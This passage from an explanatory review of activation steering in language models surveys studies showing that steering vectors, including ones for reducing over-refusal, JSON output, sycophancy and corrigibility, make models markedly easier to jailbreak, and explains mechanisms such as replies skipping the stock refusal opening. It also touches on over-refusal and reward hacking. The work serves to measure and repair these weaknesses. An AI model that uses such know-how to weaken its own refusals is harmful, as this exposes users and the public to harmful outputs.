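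Ong and colleagues found that one pattern explained about 64% of the variance in all three models. At one end, the model elaborates by showing more initiative, giving more examples and building explanations step by step. At the other end, it is terse and punchy and answers only what the user asked. The matrix had the equivalent of about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 when the researchers shuffled its entries.

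Steering seems to make behaviors change together when they usually vary more independently. Across the unsteered model's replies, the largest pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variance. If the judge had simply been scoring the same quality under several names, the behaviors would have risen and fallen together in those replies too. Much of a vector's effect, whatever its label, is to make the model say more or say less.

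A list of side effects can therefore overstate the number of separate problems. Suppose steering toward conciseness reduces examples, initiative, background explanation and hedging. All four may have fallen simply because a terse reply has less of everything. To test this for hedging, we can check whether it fell further than the general shift toward terseness would predict. Suppose the predicted fall is 0.30 points. If the measured fall is 0.35, hedging probably fell with everything else, and a vector that shortens replies less would have smaller side effects. If the measured fall is 0.70, the vector has a further effect on hedging that needs its own explanation.

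A side effect explained in this way can still be harmful. A user who needed the missing caveat is just as badly off when the examples disappear too.

The pattern also fits large effects better than typical ones. It accounted for about 70% of the squared size of the significant effects, but 43 to 50% of individual effects were due more to something else, and at least 80% kept their sign after the researchers subtracted the pattern. This matters particularly for safety, because the pattern accounted for only 41 to 43% of the squared size of effects on four core safety behaviors in the Gemma models, and 60% in Qwen2.5-7B. An engineer who saw no change in how much a Gemma model elaborates could not conclude that its refusals were unchanged.

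### Response length

Longer replies have more room for examples, caveats and suggestions, and a judge model may give them higher scores for length itself. Length alone could therefore produce a pattern of elaboration and terseness. It is clearly involved, because the steered behaviors' positions on the pattern correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with how much steering each one lengthened or shortened the replies.

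Ong and colleagues tested whether reply length could explain the side effects. They predicted each side effect by multiplying the vector's effect on length by the measured behavior's usual sensitivity to length. These predictions explained only 11 to 19% of the variance. They also estimated how each score depends on length in unsteered replies, subtracted the length-related part from the steered scores and rebuilt the matrix. The main pattern then explained 71 to 76% of the variance, more than before the correction, so a simple preference for long replies is unlikely to have produced it.

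Correcting for length can also hide part of a real change. If steering makes a model give more examples, the examples make the reply longer, so subtracting the effect of length removes some of the effect of steering. Reporting both scores makes sense because the uncorrected one shows what a user would notice and the corrected one helps to explain it.

*SteeringSafety* has a different problem with length, because Siu and colleagues cut off written replies after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. A warning or flattering remark may fall after the cutoff if the steered model opens with a longer preamble. The score for that behavior would then change even if the full reply still contained it. Ong and colleagues largely avoided this by allowing up to 4,096 tokens.

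### How far to trust the judges

Both studies rely on judge models for behaviors with no answer key. Ong and colleagues gave their judge (Gemma-4-31B) a definition of the behavior, the prompt, the reply and an example of each of four ratings. They then averaged the four ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, rather than using only the most likely one. For example, probabilities of 10% for a rating of 2, 60% for 3 and 30% for 4 would give a score of 3.2.

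This makes the scores sensitive to small differences but harder to interpret. An average change of 0.2 could mean that one reply in five moved up a whole level. It could also mean that every reply changed in a way that made the judge slightly more inclined toward the higher rating but that a user might never notice.

A second judge from a different model family, Qwen-3.6-27B, re-scored some of the replies, and its 34,840 scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. This is reassuring, but all three matrices use only the first judge's scores. The correlation also pools many behaviors, so it could be high because the judges agree that most replies contain few jokes and plenty of explanation, even if they disagree about which reply is funnier. Both judges are also language models, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

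The comparison with human judgment was much less favorable. For each of 15 behaviors in the main results, a person rated 20 replies without seeing the judge's scores. The researchers had set a rank correlation of 0.70 as the passing mark, and only four behaviors reached it: detecting harmful intent (1.00), empathy (0.99), simplicity for novices (0.87) and use of analogies (0.81). The lowest correlation was 0.30. Initiative and giving examples both failed, although six of the nine strongest side effects that the paper lists for Gemma-3-4B are changes in one or the other.

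This check was too weak to validate the judge or to show that it is useless. The only rater was an author of the paper, who corrected ratings drafted by a language model. The drafts may have pulled the ratings toward the scores a judge model would give, which would make the agreement look better than it was. With only 20 replies, a true correlation of 0.70 could also easily be measured as anything from about 0.4 to 0.9, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

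The evidence that steering changes many behaviors at once is stronger than the evidence that the changes are labeled correctly. The effects reappeared on separate prompts, and steering along a random direction barely changed the scores, so the judge was responding to real differences in the text. It is much less certain that a person would call those differences "initiative".

Siu and colleagues had stronger human checks for some of their measures. On 100 outputs, people agreed with the judge 96% of the time about whether the model had complied with a harmful request. On another 100, they agreed 93% of the time about whether a factual answer was correct. For the social behaviors, the team relied on an earlier human study of the same judge, GPT-4o. That study found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half of the replies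 show the behavior, a kappa of 0.71 corresponds to about 86% agreement. The judge is therefore least reliable on the social behaviors, which also had the largest side effects, and Siu and colleagues treat those results as trends, not precise measurements.

Random errors by a judge tend to make side effects look smaller. If a judge mislabels 10% of replies at random, a true rise in sycophancy from 30% to 50% looks like a rise from 34% to 50%. Errors that depend on the steering are more dangerous. If a vector makes replies warmer and the judge mistakes warmth for sycophancy, the engineer will see a side effect that isn't there, and collecting more replies will only make it look more certain. To catch this, people need to check the judge's accuracy on steered replies as well as ordinary ones.

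### Behaviors that no list includes

Even a long list of behaviors includes only those its authors thought to test. The datasets in *SteeringSafety* would not show whether a model had stopped asking clarifying questions, and Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviors do not include doing arithmetic correctly. Both studies mainly tested short exchanges in which the model had no tools, so neither would show whether an agent had become more willing to delete files without asking.

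Because the matrix has a small number of patterns, the listed behaviors will give some warning of changes in an unlisted behavior that is mostly a matter of elaboration. But roughly half of the individual side effects did not mainly follow the elaboration pattern, so many unlisted changes could go unnoticed.

An engineer can also search for changes without a list of behaviors to check. For example, they can show a reader a steered and an unsteered reply to the same prompt, in random order, and ask how the replies differ. Any difference that keeps coming up can be added to the list of behaviors to measure. If the reader can still pick out the steered reply when both replies score the same on every listed behavior, steering has changed something the list doesn't cover.

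None of this helps if the prompts never elicit the behavior. Ong and colleagues included borderline-harmful requests but did not test their steered models against jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé III did. They found that steering to reduce over-refusal left general ability and the refusal of harmful requests intact but made the models substantially easier to jailbreak.

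## Side effects that ordinary test prompts do not reveal

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request, or surrounds it with other text, so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. An engineer who steers a model to refuse less will usually check that it still refuses plainly harmful requests. Several studies from 2026 found that a steered model can pass this check and still be much easier to jailbreak.

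### Three levels of specificity

Goyal and Daumé III divide specificity into three levels. General specificity means that the steered model still writes fluently and keeps unrelated skills, such as arithmetic. Control specificity means that behaviors closely related to the one being steered stay the same on ordinary prompts. Robust specificity means that those related behaviors also stay the same when prompts are adversarial or otherwise differ from the examples used to compute the steering vector. The table shows what each level requires in the two cases they tested.

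| | Steering to reduce over-refusal | Steering to follow a supplied document |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change | Answer harmless requests that sound harmful | Give the document's answer when it contradicts what the model learned in training |
| General | Write fluently, keep knowledge and math | Write fluently, keep knowledge and math |
| Control | Refuse harmful requests | Answer correctly without a document |
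| Robust | Refuse harmful requests inside a jailbreak | Answer correctly when the document is irrelevant |

The same levels apply to other goals. An engineer who steers a model toward conciseness might test at the control level whether it still hedges when the evidence is uncertain, and at the robust level whether it still does so when the user insists on a one-word answer.

### Safety under adversarial prompts

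For the over-refusal case, Goyal and Daumé III steered Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B with five methods. One adds a difference of means, another adds the weights of a probe, and a third adds a vector optimized to make good answers more likely. The fourth, ReFT-r1, combines a probe with optimization. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, removes a direction for mistaken refusals after adjusting it to preserve justified ones.

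Each method had 256 training examples, including harmful requests paired with refusals. The experimenters chose the steering strength that gave the widest gap, on 100 validation examples, between how often the model answered harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones. The setup therefore favored vectors that preserve justified refusals.

The robustness test combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 adversarial prompts. The safety score was one minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, and the steered rows show changes from the unsteered model.

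| | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference of means | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Probe | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Optimized vector | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalization | +0.09 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

Safety on plain harmful requests changed little, except with the probe. Under adversarial prompts, it fell by between 0.19 and 0.30, which the paper also reports as a relative drop of 35–55% (0.19/0.55 to 0.30/0.55).

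Safety under adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 0.05 to 0.18 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.10 to 0.16 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.08 to 0.15 in Llama-3.2-3B. Scores on knowledge and math tests mostly held up. The clearest exception was the optimized vector in Qwen2.5-7B, which cut MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33, a drop that an ordinary check would have caught.

Within a model, methods that reduced over-refusal more also tended to weaken safety under attack more. In three of the four models, the method that reduced over-refusal least also weakened safety under attack least.

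Including the refusal examples in the training data made little difference for most methods, but it reduced the optimized vector's loss of safety from 0.32 to 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.22 to 0.05 in Qwen2.5-7B. The vector's gain in harmless requests answered also shrank, from 0.10 to 0.04 in both models, so it may have been safer only because it had a weaker effect overall.

The 2,500 tests contain only 25 different jailbreaks, so they provide less information about new attacks than one might expect from so many tests. Adding more harmful requests would make the average for those 25 more precise but would provide little information about other jailbreaks.

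### Why plain requests missed the change

To look for an explanation, Goyal and Daumé III plotted activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B on the two axes along which the activations varied most. Plain harmful requests were well separated from harmless ones, but harmful requests inside a jailbreak lay much closer to the harmless ones. They conclude that steering the model toward answering harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones.

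Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, so the first requests the model stops refusing are those it was already closest to accepting. Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score and refuses anything above 5. A plain harmful request scores 10, a disguised one scores 6, and a harmless request that sounds harmful scores 5.5. Lowering every score by 0.75 fixes the mistaken refusal, and the model still refuses the two harmful requests. Lowering them by 1.5 also lets the disguised request through, but the plain one still scores 8.5, so a test with only plain requests gives the same result at both strengths. If the disguised request had scored 5.2, any strength that fixed the mistaken refusal would also have let the disguised request through.

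This can explain some of the measured gap. Suppose refusal scores follow a bell curve of the same width for plain and disguised requests. Lowering all the scores by 0.75 standard deviations would reduce safety from 0.97 to 0.87 on plain requests and from 0.55 to 0.27 on disguised ones. The probe's actual results in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.87 and 0.25. For the difference of means, though, the same assumption and the small loss on plain requests imply a loss of about 0.16 on disguised requests, but the actual loss was 0.28.

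The results for Gemma-2-2B fit this explanation less well. All five methods slightly raised its safety on plain requests but lowered it under attack, which a uniform shift could not produce. The increases were small enough to be chance, but steering may also affect responses to disguised requests differently from responses to plain ones.

The plot is only suggestive evidence because it shows two dimensions out of thousands. Two requests can lie close together in it and still differ along an axis that affects whether the model refuses.

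### Following irrelevant documents

In the other case, which involved no safety training, Goyal and Daumé III steered the same models to trust a supplied document over what they had learned in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of answers that matched the document from 0.35 to between 0.52 and 0.57. Without a document, accuracy changed by at most 0.07 in any of the four models.

Then the experimenters supplied documents that were on the right topic but did not answer the question. For example, one question was who won a college basketball championship in 1994, and the document named the 1996 winner. Steering made the models easier to mislead with such documents. Accuracy fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.25 to between 0.01 and 0.08 in Qwen2.5-7B.

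The scoring may overstate how often the models were misled. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original answer, so a reply that the document did not cover 1994 would also have scored zero. Such a reply is unhelpful if the model knows the answer, but it is a much smaller failure than naming the wrong team. Reading a sample of the wrong answers would show how common each kind was.

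A later study, *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), also steered models toward or away from supplied text and then tested them without a conflicting document. The models kept much of their accuracy, though steering toward the text lowered it more on some datasets. These tests correspond to the control level, where Goyal and Daumé III also found little damage.

### Harmless data and harmless aims

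Reducing over-refusal deliberately changes when a model refuses, so some loss of safety is unsurprising. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) also tested a vector with no obvious connection to refusal, built from 400 prompts with and without a request to answer in JSON. They built a second vector, for compliance, from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a compliant reply and the opening of a refusal.

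Both vectors worked as intended. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON replies by 6 to 13 percentage points, and compliance steering cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to 400 harmful requests, first as written and then under an automated attack that rewrites each request based on the model's replies.

| Model and test | Unsteered | Compliance steering | JSON steering |
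|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain | 0% | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, plain | 2.0% | 38.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-7B, plain | 3.3% | 25.5% | 15.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, attack | 77.0% | 94.3% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, attack | 71.0% | 81.3% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-7B, attack | 71.0% | 93.5% | 90.3% |

Unlike in the over-refusal experiment, plain requests were enough to expose the damage. In Llama-3-8B, the increase was even larger with plain requests than with the attack, partly because the attack already succeeded 71% of the time without steering, so its success rate could rise by at most 29 points. Adversarial tests are therefore not always more sensitive. A test reveals most when the unsteered model refuses some of its prompts and complies with others.

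Some of the difference probably also comes from how each team chose its steering strength. Goyal and Daumé III looked for a strength that kept refusals of harmful requests high. Xiong and colleagues chose the strength of their compliance vector partly for a low refusal rate on a set of harmful questions, and they applied the vector at nine layers, so their compliance results are a poor estimate of what a careful engineer would see. Their JSON results are more surprising because they do not have this problem. For those, the team chose the layer by how often the model produced valid JSON and set the strength with a formula.

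The size of the JSON effect is uncertain, however. On another set of plain harmful requests, JSON steering reduced refusals by 2 to 15 points as scored by one judge model, and by 3 to 5 points as scored by a second. The judges' scores also differed for the unsteered Llama-3-8B, whose refusal rate was 25% under one and 86% under the other. Refusals fell in every model under both judges, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The comparison was only with unsteered models, so it does not show whether a random vector of the same length would have reduced refusals as much.

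Xiong and colleagues suggest that the damage happens in the first few words of a reply. Steering changed the model's word probabilities most at the start and much less later. Safety-trained models usually begin a refusal with a stock phrase, and a reply that opens with a JSON bracket or "Sure" skips that phrase. The model then tends to continue without refusing. Steering only after the opening words would directly test this explanation.

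The version of *Steering Externalities* accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also reports in its abstract that vectors for truthfulness and reasoning weakened safety, although developers would normally expect both to improve a model.

### Larger models

Goyal and Daumé III tested no models above 8 billion parameters. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested models of up to 32 billion. They steered six models toward or away from traits such as openness and sycophancy, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests. They presented the requests in plain form and inside two simple adversarial templates. The table gives the average absolute change in the rate of unsafe answers, in percentage points.

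| Model | Plain requests | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter model looks like one of the least affected when tested with plain requests, but it is among the most affected when tested with the templates. The templates revealed no additional side effects in the 3-billion-parameter model, so a developer who tested a vector only on a small model could easily miss the problem. The larger models all come from one family, so the pattern may not hold in others.

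The averages also obscure effects in opposite directions. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made jailbreaks more successful, while steering toward coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful. The team attributes these differences largely to how much each vector overlaps with the model's refusal direction.

### Tuning on adversarial prompts

Goyal and Daumé III doubt that adding jailbreaks to the examples used to build or adjust the vector would be enough to solve the problem, because a vector tuned on known attacks may not work against new ones.

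Even plain harmful requests may help a little when used to build the vector. Xiong and colleagues built another compliance vector from 50 harmless prompts with compliant replies and 50 harmful prompts with refusals. Under attack, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 76% of the time with this vector, compared with 93% with the original vector and 73% without steering. But the new vector reduced refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 1%, or one prompt in the test of 100, so it may have preserved safety mainly because it steered the model very little.

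In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) provide stronger evidence. They used harmful requests, both in plain form and inside three kinds of jailbreak, to learn a correction that removes one direction from a finished steering vector. They applied it to vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in three models, then also tested with three kinds of attack not used in the tuning.

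Averaged over all attacks and behaviors, the original vectors raised the attack success rate in Qwen2.5-14B from 9.0% to 26.8%. With the corrected vectors, it was 7.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the original vectors raised the rate from 1.5% to 12.5%, and with the corrected vectors it was 2.3%. At every strength tested, the corrected vectors kept the success rate of the unfamiliar attacks no more than 5 percentage points above the unsteered model's. In Qwen2.5-7B, two of the three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 6 to 40 points less often than without steering. The corrected vectors mostly kept their intended effects, although positive steering in Qwen2.5-14B retained only about 75% of its effect.

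The correction also has to avoid making the model refuse harmless requests. Li and Kasneci limited both false refusals and changes to the intended behavior while learning the direction. On borderline harmless requests, the corrected models refused at most 3.2 percentage points more often than the unsteered ones. When they removed both limits for one vector in Llama-3.1-8B, attacks almost never succeeded, but false refusals rose by 50 points. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the model is also tested on harmless requests.

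These results weaken but do not remove the objection that tuning cannot carry over to unfamiliar attacks. The three held-out attacks were all published methods, and a future attacker could search for prompts that work specifically against the corrected model.

*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair steering vectors by adjusting them using 32 harmless and 32 harmful prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original corrigibility vector raised the rate of harmful compliance from 28.7% to 45.0%, and the adjusted vector brought it below 28.7%. But the paper measured harmful compliance only on direct requests, without an adversarial test, so the adjusted vector could still have the weakness that Goyal and Daumé III found.

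Over-refusal is also likely to be harder to correct than the behaviors Li and Kasneci chose. A model can become more corrigible without changing what it refuses, so part of a corrigibility vector may harm safety and contribute little else. A vector against over-refusal has to change what the model refuses. Correcting it requires separating harmless requests that sound harmful from harmful requests that sound harmless, and jailbreaks are designed to make the two hard to distinguish.

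## Why other behaviors move, and how far this can be predicted

Building a steering vector can introduce unwanted components, like those that Li and Kasneci removed. Even without them, a vector can have side effects because of how the model stores concepts and how its later layers process the changed activations.

### Differences between the examples

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an effect in image generation similar to that of the conciseness vector that also contains bluntness. If the prompts for "old" mostly describe men, steering a picture toward old age also changes the person's gender.

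Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured this problem in a language model by deliberately biasing the data. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five groups by topic. They built vectors from two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. With the skewed data, the vector (the concept's average activation minus the average over all the concepts) had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction.

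The benchmark score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. It recovered to 0.583 when the team removed the topic direction from the skewed vector, which is good evidence that the topic caused the loss. The skew was deliberate and extreme, so these figures do not measure how contaminated an ordinary vector is.

The unwanted difference can also be the answer itself. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model always answered "entailment". This was right for inferring "Bob is a friend of Alice" from "Alice is a friend of Bob", but wrong for inferring "Alice is married to Alice" from "Alice is married to Bob".

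The researchers subtracted the average activation on the model's failures from the average on its successes, and added the resulting vector near the end of the network. Accuracy on the contradictions rose from 0% to 100%. But when they applied the same vector to problems the model could already solve, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" there too. The successes and failures used to build the vector had different labels, so it captured a preference for a label rather than an ability to reason. A trivia test would have missed this, since "contradiction" is never the answer to a trivia question.

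Collecting more examples does not solve either problem. If the new examples have the same bias, the average becomes more precise but no less biased.

### Overlapping directions

Even with perfectly matched examples, steering can still change other behaviors because the directions for different concepts likely overlap. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents many more concepts than that. According to the usual explanation, called superposition, the overlap is slight and causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

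Suppose a part of the model reads a behavior off the activation h by taking its dot product with a vector r of length 1. A push of length s along the direction v changes this reading by

r·(h + s·v) − r·h = s(r·v)

Since r and v both have length 1, r·v is their cosine. With s = 10, a cosine of 0.15 shifts the reading by 1.5. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, which shifts it by 0.16. The activation h cancels out, so the shift is the same on every prompt.

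Whether a shift of 1.5 changes behavior depends on how much the reading normally varies. If its standard deviation across prompts is 5, a shift of 1.5 is modest, but it can still move prompts across a threshold if they were already close to it, as disguised harmful requests seem to be.

The directions that carry meaning in a real model are spread unevenly. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) defines collateral damage as the squared shift s²(r·v)², averaged over all the other directions that carry meaning. (The paper also keeps the activation's length fixed, so its formula uses the actual change in the activation in place of s·v.) If those directions were spread evenly, the average would depend only on the length of the push, but if they cluster, a push toward a cluster moves many readings at once.

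Suppose 1,000 readouts each have a cosine of 0.3 with a common direction and are otherwise unrelated. Any two of them have a cosine of only about 0.09, so they look almost independent. But a push of length 10 along the common direction shifts every one of them by 3, while a push of the same length in a random direction typically shifts each by about 0.16.

Nobody can list all the meaningful directions in a model, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate damage with a substitute measure that gives more weight to steering along directions where ordinary activations are large. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between this measure and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is weaker evidence for the measure than the correlations suggest, because stronger steering would increase the measured damage and reduce accuracy even if the measure gave more weight to the wrong directions.

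### What later layers do to the push

The readout formula holds at the layer where the steering vector is added. If the model reads out a behavior several layers later, the effect on that behavior depends on how the layers in between have changed the added vector.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced refusal vectors through three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their effect traveled mainly through the values in the attention layers and through the feedforward blocks, and part of it went straight to the output layer. An attention head takes a weighted average of value vectors from the tokens so far, with weights that sum to 1. If steering adds the same vector at every token, every value vector shifts by the same amount, and so does the average, whichever tokens the head attends to. Apart from rescaling between layers, this part of the effect is the same for every prompt.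 But feedforward neurons have thresholds, so the same steering vector can switch a neuron on for one prompt and have no effect on it for another.

Because of these later steps, perpendicular directions can still affect each other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on either of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly later layers represented the other. The paper therefore proposes a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction not change how strongly any layer represents the other.

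Pushes that start out different can also become more alike. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studied how a model detects steering. Pushes toward 18 different concepts all turned toward the same "detection" direction between layers 28 and 41, and by nearly the same amount. A shared component like this would give unrelated vectors some of the same side effects. It might contribute to the pattern of elaboration and terseness that Ong and colleagues found, but neither study tested that, and models that have not learned to detect steering may behave differently.

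The layer where a vector is added also matters. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve reasoning worked about equally well at different layers, but the change made by an early vector did not simply turn into the later vector as it passed through the model. Two vectors with the same benefit can therefore work through different mechanisms, so finding no side effects from one is weak evidence that the other has none.

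### Activations outside the normal range

A strong push can also put the model in a state that it never reaches on its own. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a randomly steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching the activation that any prompt produces. This is true even of tiny, harmless pushes, because there are only countably many possible prompts, and countably many points take up no volume in a continuous space. How far the activation moves and whether later layers respond to the difference matter more than whether it matches exactly.

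*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a small network to show what can go wrong. Each of the network's activation vectors has four numbers, and the network answers "A" if any of three neurons fires and "B" otherwise. Inputs whose correct answer is A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs whose correct answer is B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference of means, A minus B, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

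The third neuron fires only when the first two numbers add up to more than the last two, which never happens for the four ordinary activations. Adding the difference of means to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes the third neuron fire while the other two stay inactive. The answer changes from B to A, as intended, but through a neuron that plays no part in ordinary A answers.

In an extended version of the network, the third neuron also supports a third answer, C, which depends on a separate input from the context. Once the push has activated the neuron, any context value above 0.75 produces C. Without the push, the value would have to be at least 1. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would see no side effect. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change, and note that ruling out such changes would require testing every possible context.

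The toy network proves that these effects are possible but not that they are common. Grant and colleagues also found that three widely used interventions moved activations outside their usual distribution in real networks, but some of that movement may be harmless, because a change has no effect on behavior if it doesn't affect what later layers compute.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the departure itself affects a model's output. In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers lie around a loop in the order of the week. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be less than a quarter of the radius from the center,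 where no day is close.

Moving the activation along the straight line made the model's probabilities jump between days that are not neighbors, and sometimes favor unrelated words. Moving it around the loop shifted the probabilities smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Across tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages, moving along the straight line took the outputs about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs, on average, as moving around the loop.

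These concepts have a known order, and the experiment replaced activations with points on a path between two averages. The shape of conciseness or caution is less clear, as is whether an ordinary steering vector for either cuts across that shape. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) comes closer to everyday steering. It steered a Llama model with sparse autoencoder features, often with a push at least as long as the activation itself, then used a generative model of ordinary activations to move the result back toward the normal range. This made the text more fluent at a given concept strength, so some of the lost fluency must have come from leaving the normal range and not from the concept.

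Steering can change a model's behavior without moving its activations far from normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) changed a Gemma 3 model's stated confidence with interventions that kept the cosine between the original and altered activations above 0.99 and changed their length by no more than 10%. The same interventions at the next token moved activations about as far but had a markedly different effect on confidence, so general disruption is a poor explanation for the result. However, the cosine check is weak on its own because unaltered activations from different prompts had cosines of about 0.997 or more. An intervention can therefore keep the cosine near 1 while making an unusual change along a direction that normally varies little.

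*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) argues for steering fewer tokens and steering them less strongly. If each steered token independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing some incidental effect, steering all 1,000 tokens of a reply gives a 63% chance of at least one such effect, while steering 100 of them gives about 10%.

Activations leaving their normal range probably explain much of the broken text and lost ability at high strengths. This is a less convincing explanation for the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured, which appeared while the text was still intact and mostly grew in proportion to strength. Either overlapping directions or later layers that transform small changes roughly linearly would produce that pattern.

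### Overlap with the refusal direction

If overlap explains side effects, an engineer could predict them by computing cosines before steering. Li and colleagues, who measured how steering affects jailbreaks, tested this for refusal. They built a refusal direction for each of six models from harmful and harmless requests, choosing the candidate that best controlled refusal. For nine steering vectors, they then compared the cosine with that direction to the increase in jailbreak success per unit of steering strength.

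Under one adversarial template, a straight line relating a vector's cosine with the refusal direction to its effect on attack success explained 85 to 91% of the variation in five models. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction, such as those for sycophancy and self-awareness, made attacks more successful, while vectors that pointed along it made them less successful. In the largest model, a 0.1 increase in the cosine went with a drop of about 19 percentage points in the attack success rate per unit of steering strength.

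In the sixth and smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine explained only 2% of the variation under that template. Steering had barely changed the success rate there, so there was little to explain. On plain requests and under a second template, the cosine explained 66% and 88% of the variation. The relationship also held for harmless requests in the Qwen models, where a vector pointing against the refusal direction reduced mistaken refusals and one pointing along it increased them.

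There were only nine vectors, and their cosines fell into two groups, one negative and one positive. A line through two groups can fit well even if the cosine barely predicts the order within each group.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the overlap causes the effect by removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, which makes r·v zero. The effect on refusal should then vanish according to the readout formula, but the average change in attack success shrank by only 15 to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest.

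The paper offers two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, so that removing one leaves the others. Later layers may also rebuild the deleted part from what remains, as can happen with perpendicular directions. Either would allow a steering vector's cosine with the measured refusal direction to predict an effect that the overlap mostly does not cause. A vector that overlaps with the measured direction may tend to overlap with the unmeasured ones too.

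Ong and colleagues ran the same kind of check with 46 to 51 vectors per model and found no useful relationship. The correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in their three models. The check would be useful only if the correlation were clearly positive, but the upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19.

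Differences between the two studies could explain much of their disagreement. Li and colleagues measured harmful answers, and the relationship was generally steepest under attack. Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the model refused across 96 prompts, but only 16 were borderline-harmful, so refusal had little room to change on most of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the one model in both studies, Li and colleagues steered at layer 19 of 28 and Ong and colleagues at layer 13. Li and colleagues also looked for a layer where the refusal direction was prominent, so they may have found a relationship that exists only at some layers.

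An engineer can reasonably treat a strongly negative cosine with a well-tested refusal direction as a warning, but a cosine near zero doesn't show that a vector is safe. Even in the study by Li and colleagues, vectors with exactly zero overlap kept most of their effect on safety.

### When A raises B but B lowers A

Cosines do little better across other behaviors. Ong and colleagues used the cosine between each pair of steering vectors to predict the entries of their cross-effect matrix, testing on behaviors left out of the fit. The cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but which version was best differed between models, so an engineer would need to measure the side effects to know which to use.

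The cosine of A with B also equals that of B with A, so it can't capture differences between how steering A affects B and how steering B affects A. Among pairs where steering each behavior significantly changed the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs, as with thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty in Gemma-3-4B. When the team tested both effects in each of these pairs together, prompt by prompt, it confirmed the opposite signs in 39 of 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

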